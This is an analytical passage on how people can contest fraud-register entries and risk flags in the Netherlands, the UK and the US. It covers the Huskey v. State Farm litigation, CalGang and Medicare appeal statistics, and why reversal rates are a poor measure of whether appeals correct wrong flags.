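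The finance minister set out the rules for the external register in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Mutluer en Nijboer* (2023). To register someone, an insurer must be able to show that the conduct could amount to a criminal offence and that it has enough evidence of the person's involvement, but it does not need a conviction. In principle, it should also report the offence to the police. Lawyers often describe the standard as a suspicion stronger than "a reasonable suspicion of guilt", the level at which Dutch police may treat someone as a suspect. The entry must also be proportionate, meaning that the need to warn other institutions outweighs the harm to the person.

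A challenge then goes through the following steps:

1. The insurer tells the person about the entry. It may delay this, for example to protect a criminal investigation, but must record why. If it has said nothing, it must tell the person once another insurer's check produces a match.
2. The person objects to the insurer, which must decide within a month. If it accepts the objection, it ends the entry immediately.
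3. If the insurer rejects the objection, the person can take it to the company's board.
4. The person can then go to Kifid, the data protection authority or a court. Disputes about health insurance go to a separate complaints body.

A dispute over a BMW reported stolen shows how long a challenge can take. The owner told the police that he had parked the car on 24 August 2022 and found it missing a week later. Data on one of his keys showed that it was last used on 22 August. The police found the car that November with a working key inside and no sign of a break-in. His insurer, ASR, concluded in May 2023 that he had staged the theft. It refused the claim, cancelled his policies, and listed him in the external registers for five years and the internal ones for eight.

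The owner objected on 31 May, saying he had mistaken the date, and ASR rejected the objection eight days later. He took the case to Kifid with a lawyer from a legal-expenses provider. BMW's records supported his denial that he had ordered another key, and an expert he hired concluded that the key found in the car was not made by BMW. In November 2024 his expert and ASR's opened the key together and found third-party electronics with no reliable production date. ASR's expert still argued that copying the data would have required one of the car's programmed keys.

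Kifid (2025) ruled in March that ASR had not shown fraud. The insurer had to delete every entry, withdraw its report to the industry's fraud centre and drop its demand for investigation costs. The owner did not have to prove who made the key, which he had never managed to do. The ruling came 22 months after ASR's letter, more than a third of the five years the external entry was due to last.

Even if the fraud finding stands, the entry may be too long. Kifid's *Uitspraak 2024 0007 Bindend* (2024) concerned homeowners who claimed for storm damage to boards on their house. Photographs showed that parts of the boards had been missing since 2021. Kifid accepted that this was fraud but cut one owner's external entry from five years to three. *Uitspraak 2023 0587 Bindend* (2023) reduced an external entry from eight years to six but left the eight-year internal entry alone, because an internal entry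 does more limited harm. A person with weak evidence against the fraud finding should therefore also explain what the entry prevents them from doing, such as insuring a car they need for work.

The wording of an entry can also be wrong. In January 2026, Kifid (2026) told the insurer Achmea to remove from its internal register a reference to a customer's failure to cooperate. The rest of the entry could stay because the customer had repeatedly abused staff on the telephone, but Kifid shortened its duration from five years to three.

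Courts can also order removal, though not every applicant succeeds. In *Vonnis Rb. Rotterdam 6 januari 2025* (2025), Rechtbank Rotterdam refused to remove or shorten Allianz's entries for the company Columbus and another claimant. A client had given Allianz a recorded telephone call that, according to the insurer, showed Columbus altering medical information to obtain compensation. Allianz had already withdrawn a separate accusation of fraud. Banks use the same register. In *Uitspraak 2026 0552 bindend* (2026), Kifid's committee refused to remove or shorten a bank's entries but stressed that the reasons for an entry must meet a high standard.

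Most successful complaints bring only partial relief. In 2022 Kifid handled 135 complaints about insurers' entries. It fully upheld 3 per cent and partly upheld 18 per cent. Mediation settled just over half, sometimes by shortening the entry. The insurers' association counted only 12 Kifid cases on fraud and external entries in the 2024 register of rulings. Four led to removal and one to a shorter entry. These figures do not measure how many entries are wrong, because most people with an entry never get a ruling.

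### The United Kingdom: Cifas and the insurance databases

A British customer first needs to find out which database holds the entry. Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation whose members include banks and insurers, runs the National Fraud Database, and the Insurance Fraud Bureau runs the Insurance Fraud Register. A third database, the Claims and Underwriting Exchange, records past claims whether or not anyone suspects fraud, so a record there is not an accusation. The customer can ask each organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, which it must normally provide within a month.

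A Cifas member must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud. Its evidence must be clear, relevant and rigorous enough for the member to report the person to the police with confidence. A fraud score alone is unlikely to meet this test, because it does not establish what the person did. For the Insurance Fraud Register, the insurer should be able to prove fraud on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). A Cifas fraud entry can last six years and an Insurance Fraud Register entry five.

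The customer should complain first to the insurer that made the entry, which has eight weeks to give its final response. Cifas can also review an entry in its own database. After the insurer's final response, the customer has six months to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free. Its final decision binds the insurer if the customer accepts it. A customer who rejects the decision can still sue.

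The ombudsman may need to consider separately whether the insurer could refuse the claim and whether it could make the entry. Evidence that the customer lied does not always entitle the insurer to refuse the claim. In *Versloot Dredging v HDI Gerling* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that a shipowner could recover on a valid claim despite telling the insurers a lie that proved irrelevant to it. A customer who fakes a receipt for a television that burglars really stole should therefore argue that the lie did not affect what the insurer owed, as well as explain why they told it.

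### The United States: disputing a claims-history report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that compile reports on consumers for insurers, lenders and employers. Insurers can buy reports of a person's past claims, such as the CLUE report from LexisNexis. If one of these reports leads an insurer to refuse or cancel cover, or to charge more for it, the customer can take the following steps:

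1. The insurer must notify the customer and name the company that supplied the report.
2. The customer has 60 days to request a free copy. They can also request one free every year without waiting for a refusal.
3. The customer disputes the mistake with the reporting company, which must investigate it, usually within 30 days and sometimes within 45.
4. The company must correct or delete anything it finds to be inaccurate or incomplete, or cannot verify.
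5. If the company keeps the disputed record, the customer can add a short statement to the file or sue.

Correcting the record works well when it wrongly lists someone else's house fire, but it does not help a customer whose four honest claims are recorded correctly, even if those claims raise their fraud score.

The Act gives less protection against fraud scores. It governs reports that one organisation compiles and supplies to another, so it generally does not cover a score that an insurer calculates for its own use. Its duty to notify customers is also limited to decisions about cover and does not apply when an insurer refuses to pay a claim. In *Hovater v. Equifax* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that a report prepared to evaluate a claim under an existing policy was not a consumer report. Some courts have taken a broader view, and a customer has a better argument if a vendor combined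 several companies' data to produce the score. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* is another obstacle for people whose false alert was never shared outside the company.

To challenge an internal score, the customer usually has to rely on the policy and state insurance law. In Illinois, for example, insurers must try in good faith to settle claims promptly and fairly once liability is reasonably clear. Only the state's insurance director can penalise a breach of that rule, but a customer suing over the policy can claim extra money for unreasonable and vexatious treatment.

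| | Netherlands | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person disputes | Entry in the external register | Entry in a fraud database | Claims-history report |
| Test for keeping it | Enough evidence of possible criminal conduct, and a proportionate entry | Clear, relevant and rigorous evidence (Cifas), or fraud more likely than not (Insurance Fraud Register) | Accurate, complete and verifiable information |
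| First answer due | One month | Eight weeks | 30 days, sometimes 45 |
| Who can overrule the company | Kifid or a court | Financial Ombudsman Service or a court | A court |

### Huskey v. State Farm

The main American lawsuit testing whether fraud screening harms one group more than another began against State Farm in December 2022. Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, had claimed for hail damage and waited nearly four months for a partial payment. Riian Wynn, a Black homeowner who joined the case later, had made a claim after a storm in March 2022 tore the roof membrane off her home and her neighbours' homes. She alleged that her claim took about three months longer than a white neighbour's similar claim and required dozens more contacts with staff.

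The lawsuit relies on a 2021 survey in which the polling company YouGov questioned 648 white and 151 Black homeowners insured by State Farm in six Midwestern states.

| Experience with a claim | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| State Farm paid within a month | 39% | 30% |
| State Farm asked for extra paperwork | 46% | 64% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% |

The paperwork gap is the strongest result. If the respondents were a random sample, the gap would be between about 9 and 27 percentage points, allowing for the margin of error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result for contacts with staff is weaker, partly because the complaint's categories overlap. People with exactly three contacts fit both "one-to-three" and "three or more".

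But the survey cannot identify the cause, because Black and white respondents may have differed in the type of damage, the size of their claims or the age of their houses. It also does not measure false positives, because respondents were not asked whether State Farm's software had flagged them. The proposed class is also very broad. It includes any Black claimant in those states who had to supply extra paperwork, had at least three contacts with staff or waited more than a month. This definition covers 134 of the 151 Black respondents.

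To explain the gap, the plaintiffs allege that State Farm used the FRISS score or similar tools, and that these relied on data correlated with race. In its motion to dismiss, State Farm (2023) called the survey's dividing lines arbitrary and objected that nothing indicated the survey had controlled for anything except race. It also argued that the plaintiffs had not identified an algorithm, explained how it was biased, or shown that it had affected their own claims. State Farm has faced separate accusations of racial discrimination from other customers, employees and agents. A spokesman said in The New York Times' *Where State Farm Sees ‘a Lot of Fraud’ Black Customers See Discrimination* (2023) that those accusations "do not reflect the State Farm culture".

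In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall let one claim continue. *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2023) explains that the plaintiffs had to allege a statistical disparity, a specific company policy, and a causal link between the two. The survey and the use of automated screening were enough at that stage, when the judge had to assume that the factual allegations were true. She held that the Fair Housing Act's ban on discrimination in services connected with a home can cover claims handling, since lenders require borrowers to insure their homes.

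She dismissed two other claims under the Act, one because the plaintiffs had not shown that State Farm made their homes unavailable, and the other because an appeals court had already held that insurance is not "financial assistance" for housing. She also rejected State Farm's argument that state insurance law ruled out the federal claim, but left the company free to raise it again. Because Huskey had cancelled her policy, she could not ask for an order governing State Farm's future conduct.

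The plaintiffs then had to find out which software State Farm used. According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a magistrate judge observed in February 2024 that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". He thought the plaintiffs' request for evidence was too broad and State Farm's proposed limits were too narrow, so he decided to have the tools identified first and leave the statistical data on claims until later.

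In April 2024 the court paused the plaintiffs' subpoenas to seven outside companies while it considered State Farm's request for a protective order. *Notification of Docket Entry* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2025) records that another magistrate judge granted that request in January 2025 and largely denied the plaintiffs' motion to force further disclosure. In February 2026, more than three years after the suit began, the two sides were still exchanging evidence and no judge had decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

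Such delays seem to be common when claimants cannot see the evidence. In Stewart's survey of legal challenges to algorithms, 17 of the 28 cases without access were unresolved, compared with 31 of the 140 with some access. Claimants in newer cases may have had less time to obtain access, so this does not prove that secrecy caused the delay. *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination* (Romero, 2025) describes a case with similar allegations, brought by two elderly, disabled homeowners in Alabama.

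### The missing error rates

There is no public error rate for State Farm's claims screening, the FRISS score, or the Dutch and British fraud registers. The Dutch insurers' association publishes how many frauds its members established and how much money they saved (€95.6 million in 2024), but not how many customers they investigated and cleared.

Suppose that 200 of an insurer's 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that its software flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so about a quarter of its flags are right. Suppose also that 100 of the flagged honest claimants give up because of the paperwork. If the insurer counts every abandoned claim as prevented fraud, it will report 260 correct flags out of 650, so the burden on honest customers raises the software's apparent success rate from about 25 to 40 per cent.

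Academic tests of fraud models have a related weakness if they use an insurer's past findings as the correct answers. The Center for Economic Justice, an American consumer group, warned insurance regulators in 2021 that "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate." If investigators look harder at Black customers' claims, a model trained on their findings will flag more of those claims for investigation, which is the same feedback loop that occurs with arrest data.

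An insurer could produce better figures without waiting years for an outcome. It could publish the share of flagged claims it eventually paid in full, count abandoned claims separately, and break the figures down by group. It would also need to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims to estimate how much fraud the software misses.

### Rules on insurers' algorithms

Recent rules on insurers' algorithms often concentrate on pricing, which leaves claims screening less regulated.

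| Rule | Whether it covers fraud scores on claims | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2021 insurance law | Yes, because it covers "claims management" | No unfair discrimination through outside data or algorithms |
| American commissioners' 2023 model bulletin | Yes, in states that have adopted it | A written programme for controlling AI |
| New York's 2024 circular | No, only underwriting and pricing | Testing for discrimination, and reasons for adverse decisions |
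| EU AI Act | No, only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Duties for high-risk systems |

Under Colorado's insurance law, which is separate from the state's general AI Act, an insurer discriminates unfairly if its use of outside data or a model has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, beyond what the insurance purpose reasonably justifies. This test suits a case like Huskey's better than a ban on deliberate discrimination, but the law depends on detailed regulations for each type of insurance. The first regulation applied to life insurers in 2023, and an amendment extended the governance rules to private car and health insurers in October 2025. Neither covered home insurance, the type at issue in Huskey.

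The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. Under the bulletin, which expressly covers fraud detection, insurers should document how they test and oversee AI and have procedures for telling affected consumers that they use it. But the bulletin creates no individual right of appeal, and a regulator has to ask for the documents.

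Bailey's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* describes the association's next step, a tool for examining insurers' AI systems, which regulators in 12 states have been testing. The association planned to adopt the final version in November 2026. In an earlier survey of health insurers, it found that 92 per cent used or planned to use AI and that nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias.

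New York's circular covers underwriting decisions but not the decision to investigate a claim. It could therefore help a customer if an insurer refuses them a new policy because of an old fraud allegation. The insurer should then be able to give the specific reasons for the refusal and the source of the data.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list does not include fraud scores on claims, and its entry on credit scoring expressly exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A European customer with a fraud flag on a car claim therefore has to rely mainly on data protection law, including Article 22 of the GDPR, and on the national complaint procedure. The fraud exemption would not cover an insurer that used the same model to set someone's health premium, because health insurance pricing is on the high-risk list.

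### Testing insurers' reasons for secrecy

According to the *Class Action Complaint*, State Farm keeps its methods confidential because public disclosure of the details would undermine its work against fraud. As with police flags, this is a good reason to hide the threshold or the list of suspicious phrases, but a much weaker reason to withhold the facts that raised doubts about a particular claim.

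Sometimes the insurer has to protect a neighbour who reported the claimant, or a police investigation into staged car crashes. Neither concern applies when the flag rests on an ordinary inconsistency, such as two different dates for the same theft.

Vendors may also want to protect their designs from competitors. Courts can usually deal with this by limiting who sees the documents, and the judge in Huskey approved an agreed confidentiality order in November 2023. The parties kept arguing about disclosure, partly over how much evidence State Farm had to produce. That question turned on cost and relevance, which a confidentiality order cannot resolve.

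The BMW case is a counterexample. The owner and his lawyer received ASR's detailed technical findings on the keys, and his expert could examine the disputed key. This let him answer the accusation without learning how ASR selects claims for investigation.

An insurer that doesn't explain its doubts may also have to pay the claim. In the Achmea case, the customer had claimed €13,198 for a burglary. The company's expert wondered why a man with a single-person policy was claiming for baby items, toys and a woman's belongings, and why he had sold the house. The man explained by email that his girlfriend and children often stayed with him, and that he was moving in with his mother. Achmea still wanted an interview, and when he cancelled it, the company refused the claim. Kifid found that Achmea had never made clear why his answers were not enough, and ruled that it should pay the full amount.

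## Measuring whether the appeals work

The reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is the easiest figure for an agency to publish about its appeals. It is a poor measure of whether the procedure corrects the agency's mistakes, because it leaves out everyone who did not appeal.

### Why the reversal rate misleads

Suppose an agency flags 10,000 people, 8,000 of them wrongly. Five per cent of the people wrongly flagged appeal, and half of those appeals succeed. Two per cent of the people rightly flagged appeal, and 5 per cent of those appeals succeed.

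| | Wrongly flagged | Rightly flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeal and succeed | 200 | 2 | 202 |
| Appeal and lose | 200 | 38 | 238 |
| Do not appeal | 7,600 | 1,960 | 9,560 |

The reviewers have corrected only 200 of the 8,000 wrong flags, or 2.5 per cent, although their reversal rate of 46 per cent (202 of 440 appeals) makes them look open-minded. Losing an appeal is also poor evidence that a flag was right, since 200 of the 238 people who lost should have won.

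The share of wrong flags that appeals correct is

share of wrongly flagged people who appeal × share of those who succeed

which here is 0.05 × 0.5. Perfect reviewers could only double the result to 5 per cent, because 95 per cent of the wrongly flagged never appeal. If clearer letters made four times as many people in both groups appeal, the reviewers would correct 800 wrong flags instead of 200, but the reversal rate would still be 46 per cent.

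A change in the reversal rate is also hard to interpret. The rate may fall because the agency now flags people more carefully, so fewer appellants have a good case, or because a manager has told reviewers to be stricter.

### What to count

| Count | Compare it with |
|---|---|
| People flagged | People screened |
| People who received a notice | People flagged |
| People who appealed | People who received a notice |
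| Appeals that succeeded, in full or in part | Appeals, and the estimated number of wrong flags |
| Days from appeal to decision | How long the flag lasts |
| People corrected because of a fault found in someone else's case | Successful appeals |

The agency should publish each count separately for each group. Suppose it wrongly flags 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people. Suppose also that 4 per cent of the Black people and 8 per cent of the white people appeal, and half the appeals in each group succeed. The success rates are equal, but the agency corrects 20 wrong flags for Black people and 40 for white people.

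Figures for how long appeals take need to include unfinished cases. An agency that decides 90 appeals in 20 days each and leaves ten open for a year can truthfully report an average of 20 days for completed appeals. Agencies should also keep separate figures for complaints from people they never flagged. Such people make up most of the applicants to the American no-fly redress scheme.

The agency needs to do new work only to estimate the number of wrong flags. It cannot get this estimate from appeals, so it has to check some flags that nobody has contested.

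### California's gang database

CalGang is a database in which Californian police forces share information about suspected gang members. State law requires a yearly count of removal requests, so CalGang's figures show how people use a right to contest a police list. They are not evidence about the accuracy of software, because officers choose whom to enter.

That law followed an audit, California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), which examined the entries for 100 people at four agencies. It found inadequate support for 13 of the entries and for 131 of the 563 individual reasons officers had recorded in them. One man was recorded as admitting that he was a gang member when he was booked into jail, but the file showed that he had denied it and asked to stay with the general jail population. According to the recorded dates, 42 people across the whole database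 were under one year old when officers entered them, and 28 of those had supposedly admitted to gang membership.

Anyone who looked at these files could have spotted such mistakes, but few people knew they had a reason to ask. In the auditor's survey of police forces, fewer than 3 per cent of listed juveniles or their parents had contested a listing.

The state's justice department took over the database in January 2018. The table combines six years of reports from the California Department of Justice.

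| Year ending | Records | Requests for removal | Requests granted | Records expired | Records audited | Records that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 78,096 | 66 | 13 | 18,548 | 1,223 | 143 |
| September 2020 | 45,336 | 40 | 10 | 11,455 | 964 | 148 |
| September 2021 | 34,163 | 15 | 1 | 10,668 | 901 | 85 |
| September 2022 | 24,031 | 16 | 1 | 9,197 | 349 | 12 |
| September 2023 | 19,146 | 15 | 4 | 6,743 | 670 | 15 |
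| September 2024 | 13,691 | 25 | 4 | 7,137 | 750 | 15 |

Police granted 33 of the 177 requests, a reversal rate of 19 per cent. Over the same period 63,748 records expired, about 1,900 for every one that police removed on request, and 418 failed an audit. The expiry and audit totals count October 2019 twice because two reports cover it.

Some records that expired or failed an audit may have been correct. The California Department of Justice reported that source documents did not support the entry in 59 of the 148 audit failures in the year to September 2020. Most of the others failed because a police force had left CalGang or did not produce the documents. Even if only those 59 entries were wrong, there were almost six times as many wrong entries as requests that police granted that year.

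In the year to September 2024, 2 per cent of the audited records failed. If the other records were similar, roughly 270 of the 13,691 lacked support, while police granted four requests. The number of unsupported records could be higher, because by 2022 the California Department of Justice had switched to auditing entries made under stricter rules that took effect in 2020, and left police forces to check their own older entries. This change may also explain part of the fall in the failure rate.

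The reports do not give the number of people who received a notice, only the number of times police withheld one to protect an investigation or a child, which was five in the year to September 2024. They therefore don't show whether most of the people in the 1,600 records added that year received a notice and did nothing, or never received one. Only 28 requests came in from people asking whether they were in the database.

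By September 2025 the database was down to 9,948 records, according to the latest report from the California Department of Justice. But police may not be listing far fewer people overall. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Gang databases* (2026) quotes a state senator's claim that the number of agencies entering records fell from 214 to 19 after the 2017 reform, and that many switched to in-house databases. The reform covers only shared databases, so people on in-house lists do not have the same right to be notified or to contest their entry.

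The senator's bill would have extended the rules to all police gang databases. The California Police Chiefs Association objected that deadlines for notice and removal would interfere with investigations if they applied to case notes and other files that officers are still updating. That objection is fair for case notes but weaker for a list that officers use to label people as gang members. According to CalMatters' *SB 1210* (2026), a committee held back the bill in May 2026.

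### Medicare refusals

American health insurers publish much better data on appeals. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to government-run health insurance for older and disabled people, often require approval before a patient can have a treatment. A refusal is not a risk flag, but patients can also contest it, and the insurers must report how many do.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, leaving about 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals, which is about 380,000 decisions, or 9 per cent of all refusals.

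People probably appeal when their case is strong, so we can't assume that 80 per cent of the unchallenged refusals were wrong. But the share of refusals appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, and the reversal rate stayed above 80 per cent throughout. If the additional appeals had been much weaker, the rate should have dropped. This suggests that many of the remaining refusals would also be reversed on appeal, unless the kinds of treatment that insurers refuse have changed. KFF also points out that some refusals may have been reversed because the original request lacked a document, not because the insurer misjudged it.

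Reversal rates vary widely between companies. At Kaiser, patients appealed against 1.6 per cent of refusals and won 51 per cent of those appeals, so the company changed fewer than one refusal in 100. Centene overturned 95.5 per cent of the refusals it reconsidered. It is impossible to tell from the reversal rates alone whether Kaiser makes better decisions than Centene or is less willing to change them, and Kaiser is unusual in running its own hospitals.

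### Why few people appeal

Unlike a Medicare patient whose insurer refuses coverage, someone on a police list usually doesn't know about the decision and has no equivalent of the patient's doctor to appeal on their behalf.

Many people who are flagged never receive a notice. California's state auditor checked 129 records of juveniles whom the Los Angeles and Santa Ana police had added to CalGang after a 2014 law required notice beforehand. The police could show that they had followed the law for only 35 of them. Santa Ana had misread the law and written only to parents, while Los Angeles sent 50 of its letters after adding the juveniles to the database. The letters also did not say which criteria the child had met, so parents had nothing specific to dispute.

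Appealing also takes time and money. Someone who wants to leave CalGang must send the police supporting documents, and not being in a gang is hard to document. According to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety, a request counts as refused if the police do not answer within 30 days. The person can then petition a court, but courts decided only six petitions in the six years in the table, and none in the last three.

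Fear of the police is harder to measure. The request goes to the force that made the entry, and someone who believes officers are already watching them may not want to attract more attention. People with an uncertain immigration status have another reason not to file one, even though state rules restrict the use of CalGang for immigration enforcement.

Short deadlines stop others. Michigan's 30-day limit had this effect on claimants who had not seen the accusation in time.

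Some people don't appeal because the flag is right or has made no difference to them. An agency can find out how common this is by having outside researchers interview a sample of people who did not appeal. If most say they never understood the letter, the agency should rewrite it before hiring more reviewers.

A duty to notify can reduce the number of people police flag, which a count of appeals would not show. Police forces added 48 per cent fewer juveniles to CalGang in 2014, the year the notice law took effect, than in 2013. Sonoma and Santa Clara stopped adding juveniles altogether, and officers there said this was because of the law. The Sonoma sergeant cited the administrative burden and the likelihood that parents would refuse to believe the allegation. The auditor worried that the database would become less useful as a result. But if an officer will not make an entry that a parent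 can question, the evidence for it may have been weak.

### Checks that need no appellant

Each year the agency draws a random sample of uncontested flags, and reviewers examine them as if the people flagged had appealed. For a flag that predicts future behavior, they check whether the facts are true and current and whether the score is above the threshold.

In the earlier example, 7,600 of the 9,560 people who did not appeal (79.5 per cent) were wrongly flagged, so a sample of 400 would contain about 318 wrongly flagged people. But the reviewers in that example recognised only half the wrong flags they saw on appeal. If they do no better with the sample, they will remove about 163 flags, including four that were right, and the agency will conclude that 41 per cent of its uncontested flags are wrong.

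To correct for this, the agency can mix in test files for which it already knows the right answer, such as one containing another man's arrest. If reviewers remove 50 per cent of the flags known to be wrong and 5 per cent of those known to be right, the true share of wrong flags, *w*, satisfies

0.41 = 0.5*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* = 0.8. With a sample of 400, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and somewhat more if there are few test files. That is precise enough to distinguish a tool that is usually wrong from one that is usually right. The agency should also remove the wrong flags it finds in the sample.

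A flag should expire automatically on a fixed date unless new evidence justifies keeping it. CalGang records last five years for adults and three for minors, but the period starts again if an officer records a new reason for the listing. Someone in a heavily policed district may therefore stay listed longer than someone who behaves the same way elsewhere. To prevent this, the period should restart only if a supervisor decides that the new evidence would justify a flag by itself.

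Records expire on time only if their dates are correct. In 2016 the auditor found 628 people whose records were set to remain past the five-year limit, including 257 whose records had more than 100 years left. An officer had dated one entry 9992, so the software would not have deleted it until 9997. Even with correct dates, a mistaken entry can do harm for five years before it is deleted.

Before 2018 the police forces that used CalGang, California's shared gang database, audited themselves. They checked less than 1 per cent of records and reported the results orally at committee meetings. The state now audits records and publishes how many it checked and why some failed. Police have to remove the records that fail. An audit is more useful if the auditor picks the files at random and the agency doesn't learn which ones until it has to produce them.

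**Reopening similar cases.** When an appeal or audit proves a fault, the agency should have to find everyone else the fault affected and correct their flags. Suppose that one name-matching error caused 2,000 of the 8,000 wrong flags in the example, including 50 of the 200 that were successfully appealed. Correcting all 2,000, along with the other 150 successfully appealed flags, would raise the share of wrong flags corrected from 2.5 to about 27 per cent without any more appeals.

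Under CalGang's rules, if a group turns out not to meet the definition of a criminal gang, police must also remove the people listed as its members. The California Department of Justice reported that 211 of the 1,048 gangs audited in the year to September 2023 failed.

In 2020 the state went further and cut off access to all of the Los Angeles police's records after the force withdrew from the database, because it was concerned about their accuracy. LAist reported that Xavier Becerra, then the attorney general, also said every police department in the state should audit its own entries. Cutting off access to every record probably hid some accurate ones, but it did not require thousands of people to discover that they were listed.

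### The dispute over whether to ban the tools

The low number of appeals supports the view that no appeal procedure can make these tools acceptable. Amnesty International has proposed a ban that would cover systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that learn from data. In 2019, Liberty called for British police to stop using programs that assess individuals' risk of offending. Critics like these think an agency can use a right of appeal as cover while it continues to flag people wrongly. Green made a similar argument about human oversight.

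Amnesty wants AI risk-profiling systems banned partly because they rely on weak data, such as rearrest as a substitute for reoffending. In its report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026), Amnesty adds that human behaviour is "inherently indeterminable" and that people adapt, so more data would not solve the problem. It also cites systems that caused harm, including Australia's automated debt recovery scheme. Sweden suspended a system for detecting benefit fraud in November 2025, after investigations found that it disproportionately and wrongly flagged marginalised groups.

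The Swedish case is typical of how bad tools are discovered. Inspectors found the faults in OxRec, and an auditor found the unsupported entries in CalGang. Individual challenges have sometimes ended a programme, as in Pasco County, but usually only after years in court. Stewart's survey of court cases includes many successful challenges, but it leaves out people who never found a lawyer.

Defenders of risk tools reply that officials will judge people's risk with or without software, and that a structured tool with safeguards does this better than unaided judgement. Their best evidence is the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which most judges did worse than the tool. CalGang is also some evidence for their view, because officers chose the people on that list without a predictive model, and 13 of the 100 entries that the auditor checked still lacked adequate support. Pasco also replaced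 its original list with an unscored one that is hardly better for the people on it.

A tool that predicts better than a judge may not improve results. Virginia's sentencing tool and Chicago's heat list showed no clear effect on crime, and the randomised bail trial found no clear gain in accuracy.

The defenders' comparison also fits some uses better than others. A court has to decide whether to release a defendant, so the alternative to a score is a judge's own prediction. Police don't have to keep a list of likely future offenders, so a tool that produces one should be compared with having no list, as well as with a list that officers draw up by hand. The EU's partial ban uses a different criterion and covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits.

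Each side should be able to name results that would change its mind.

| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Ban the tools | A trial in which acting on the flags reduced violence, with accurate predictions of an outcome that police do not control, such as being shot, and no large unexplained gap between groups |
| Ban the tools because appeals cannot repair them | Random re-reviews, by people outside the agency, that find few wrong flags remaining |
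| Keep the tools with safeguards | A trial in which officials did as well without the tool, or in which having no list led to no more violence |
| Keep the tools because appeals correct their mistakes | Re-reviews that find many wrong flags among people who never appealed |

The objection to judging people by their resemblance to others would survive any such result, and defenders cannot answer it with error rates.

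A ban would also need evidence that it worked. Amnesty International defines risk profiling broadly, as an "assessment, evaluation or calculation" of likelihood, so its proposed ban could cover lists that officers compile by hand. If a law covered only software, police might switch to other tools, as they reportedly did in California by moving to databases the rules did not cover. Lawmakers could test for this by counting police visits and stops before and after the ban. If officers kept visiting the same people without the software, the ban would have ended the scoring without changing how police treated those people.
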